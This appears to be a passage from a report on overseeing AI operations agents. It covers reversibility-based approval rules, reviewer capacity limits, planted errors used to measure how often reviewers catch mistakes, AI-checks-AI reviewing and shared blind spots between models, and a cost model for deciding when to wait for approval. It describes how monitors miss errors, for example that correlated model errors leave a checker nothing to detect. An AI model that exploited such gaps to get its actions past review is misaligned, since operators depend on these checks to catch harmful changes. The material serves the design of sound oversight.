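Sorting actions by reversibility doesn't always reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied a reversibility rule to recorded runs of AI agents. The rule requires approval before any action the agent could not fully undo, and before some that could leak data. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have triggered 1,904 requests, or 1.57 per run. A simpler rule requiring approval before every change would have triggered 1,895. But the reversibility rule would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks the researchers could trace, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. All 11 extra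 cases depended on treating a visit to a website as a possible leak.

The risk labels may also be wrong. Sufi rated 148 tools with the help of an AI's suggestions, and only 75 of the ratings matched the project's own draft labels. Most of the other ratings were higher than the draft labels. A company that trusted the draft list would therefore have let through many actions that Sufi rated as harder to reverse.

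A capacity limit protects reviewers from receiving more recommendations than they can check properly. If an engineer needs ten minutes for each one, the maximum is six an hour. When agents send 20 in an hour, the other 14 should wait or go to another engineer, or the agents should slow down. The worst arrangement is to approve requests automatically after a time limit, because requests then go through unreviewed when reviewers are busiest. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can saturate, but there seems to be no published trial of such limits in an operations team.

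A company can test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some, as Anthropic did with its hired testers. In operations, the company would add known bad changes to the approval queue and make sure none could take effect even if approved.

Suppose the shop plants 20 errors in a month and its engineers catch 12, or 60%. If they also reject six real errors, there were probably about ten, so about four got through. The estimate is rough because 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate from 36% to 81%. With 100 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range would narrow to between 50% and 70%, but the engineers would spend much more time on fake requests. The planted errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones, or the shop will overestimate how many real errors its engineers catch.

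### A second AI as checker

An AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the AI it checks. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an AI, probably Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%.

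This benefit may have come from using better reviewers rather than different models. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest reviewer, did about as well as the mixed pair. A small, cheap model from another company was no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

Other studies differ on how much independence a different model adds. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models as judges of other agents' work. Their errors overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Whether that is low depends on how often each model errs. If two judges each erred independently on 20% of cases, both would be wrong in about 11% of the cases where at least one was wrong.

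*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges from different companies, and even of different technical kinds, were wrong in the same places, possibly because they all read the instructions too literally. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer, so the best available checker may also be among the least independent.

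Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models consistently make the same error, a monitor has no contradiction to detect.

A different model is most likely to help if it is about as capable as the first and has access to evidence that the first did not use. In the shop, even a checker from another company would need access to the database to find the new query. In Wang and colleagues' study, a language model reviewed records of failed runs and judged that an independent checker reading such unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of them. Fixing the task's goal and limits at the start could have done so in 67%, and checking beliefs against the real environment in 43%. Nobody reran the agents with these safeguards in place.

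The checker also needs a clear duty to check, since naming a safety lead helped teams of agents but group discussion did not. For some errors, a conventional program is a more independent checker because it doesn't share a language model's blind spots. For example, one line of code can compare 24 gigabytes with the machine's memory. Malik's system uses both kinds of check. It requires several model runs to agree on critical decisions, then applies fixed safety checks.

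### When waiting costs more than acting

Adding approvals can make a service less reliable, because an outage continues while a repair waits for approval and routine approvals wear reviewers out. The delay grows when an agent needs several attempts. Stratus retried at least five times on more than 30% of its AIOpsLab problems, so a ten-minute approval for each retry would have added at least 50 minutes to each of those problems.

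Whether to wait depends on five quantities. Let p be the chance that the recommended change is wrong, d the share of wrong changes that the reviewer catches, W the cost of making a wrong change, T the time approval takes and L the cost of each minute of outage. Waiting costs L × T and saves p × d × W on average. It is worthwhile if

p × d × W > L × T

Suppose the shop is offline at night and loses €100 a minute, and an engineer takes 20 minutes to wake up, read the request and answer. Waiting costs €2,000. In a recent benchmark, *Incident-Arena* (2026), the best agent, running GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 65% of the time on the 20 realistic repair tasks, so p is roughly 35%. This probably overstates the danger, because some failures were repairs that didn't last rather than repairs that did harm. Assume the engineer catches half of the wrong changes.

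The first change is a new cache limit. If the new limit is wrong, the system restores the old one after five more minutes of outage, which cost €500. The second change deletes a storage volume to free up space. If the volume held data the shop needed, the shop loses €50,000.

| Change | Expected cost of acting at once | Expected cost of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible (cache limit) | 35% × €500 = €175 | €2,000 + half of €175 = about €2,090 |
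| Irreversible (deleted volume) | 35% × €50,000 = €17,500 | €2,000 + half of €17,500 = €10,750 |

The shop should change the cache limit immediately but wait before deleting the volume. With these figures, waiting is worthwhile only if a wrong change would cost more than about €11,400. If the engineer caught only 13.6% of wrong changes, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold would be about €42,000, and waiting to delete the volume would barely be worthwhile.

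A better agent raises the threshold too. If only 5% of its recommendations were wrong and the engineer still caught half of those, waiting would be worthwhile only if it could prevent a loss of more than €80,000. The shop would then do better, on average, to delete the volume at once. But a small company that could not survive losing €50,000 might still reasonably wait. The calculation also leaves out correct repairs that the engineer rejects, which would add to the cost of waiting.

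Automated checks are much faster, which changes the comparison. A 14-second filter, like the one in the security study, would cost the shop about €24 per repair.

The shop can also make the deletion reversible. If its hosting provider kept deleted volumes for 48 hours and restoring one took 30 minutes, a wrong deletion noticed in time would cost €3,000 instead of €50,000. The expected cost of acting at once would fall from €17,500 to €1,050, less than the €2,525 it would cost to wait for the engineer.
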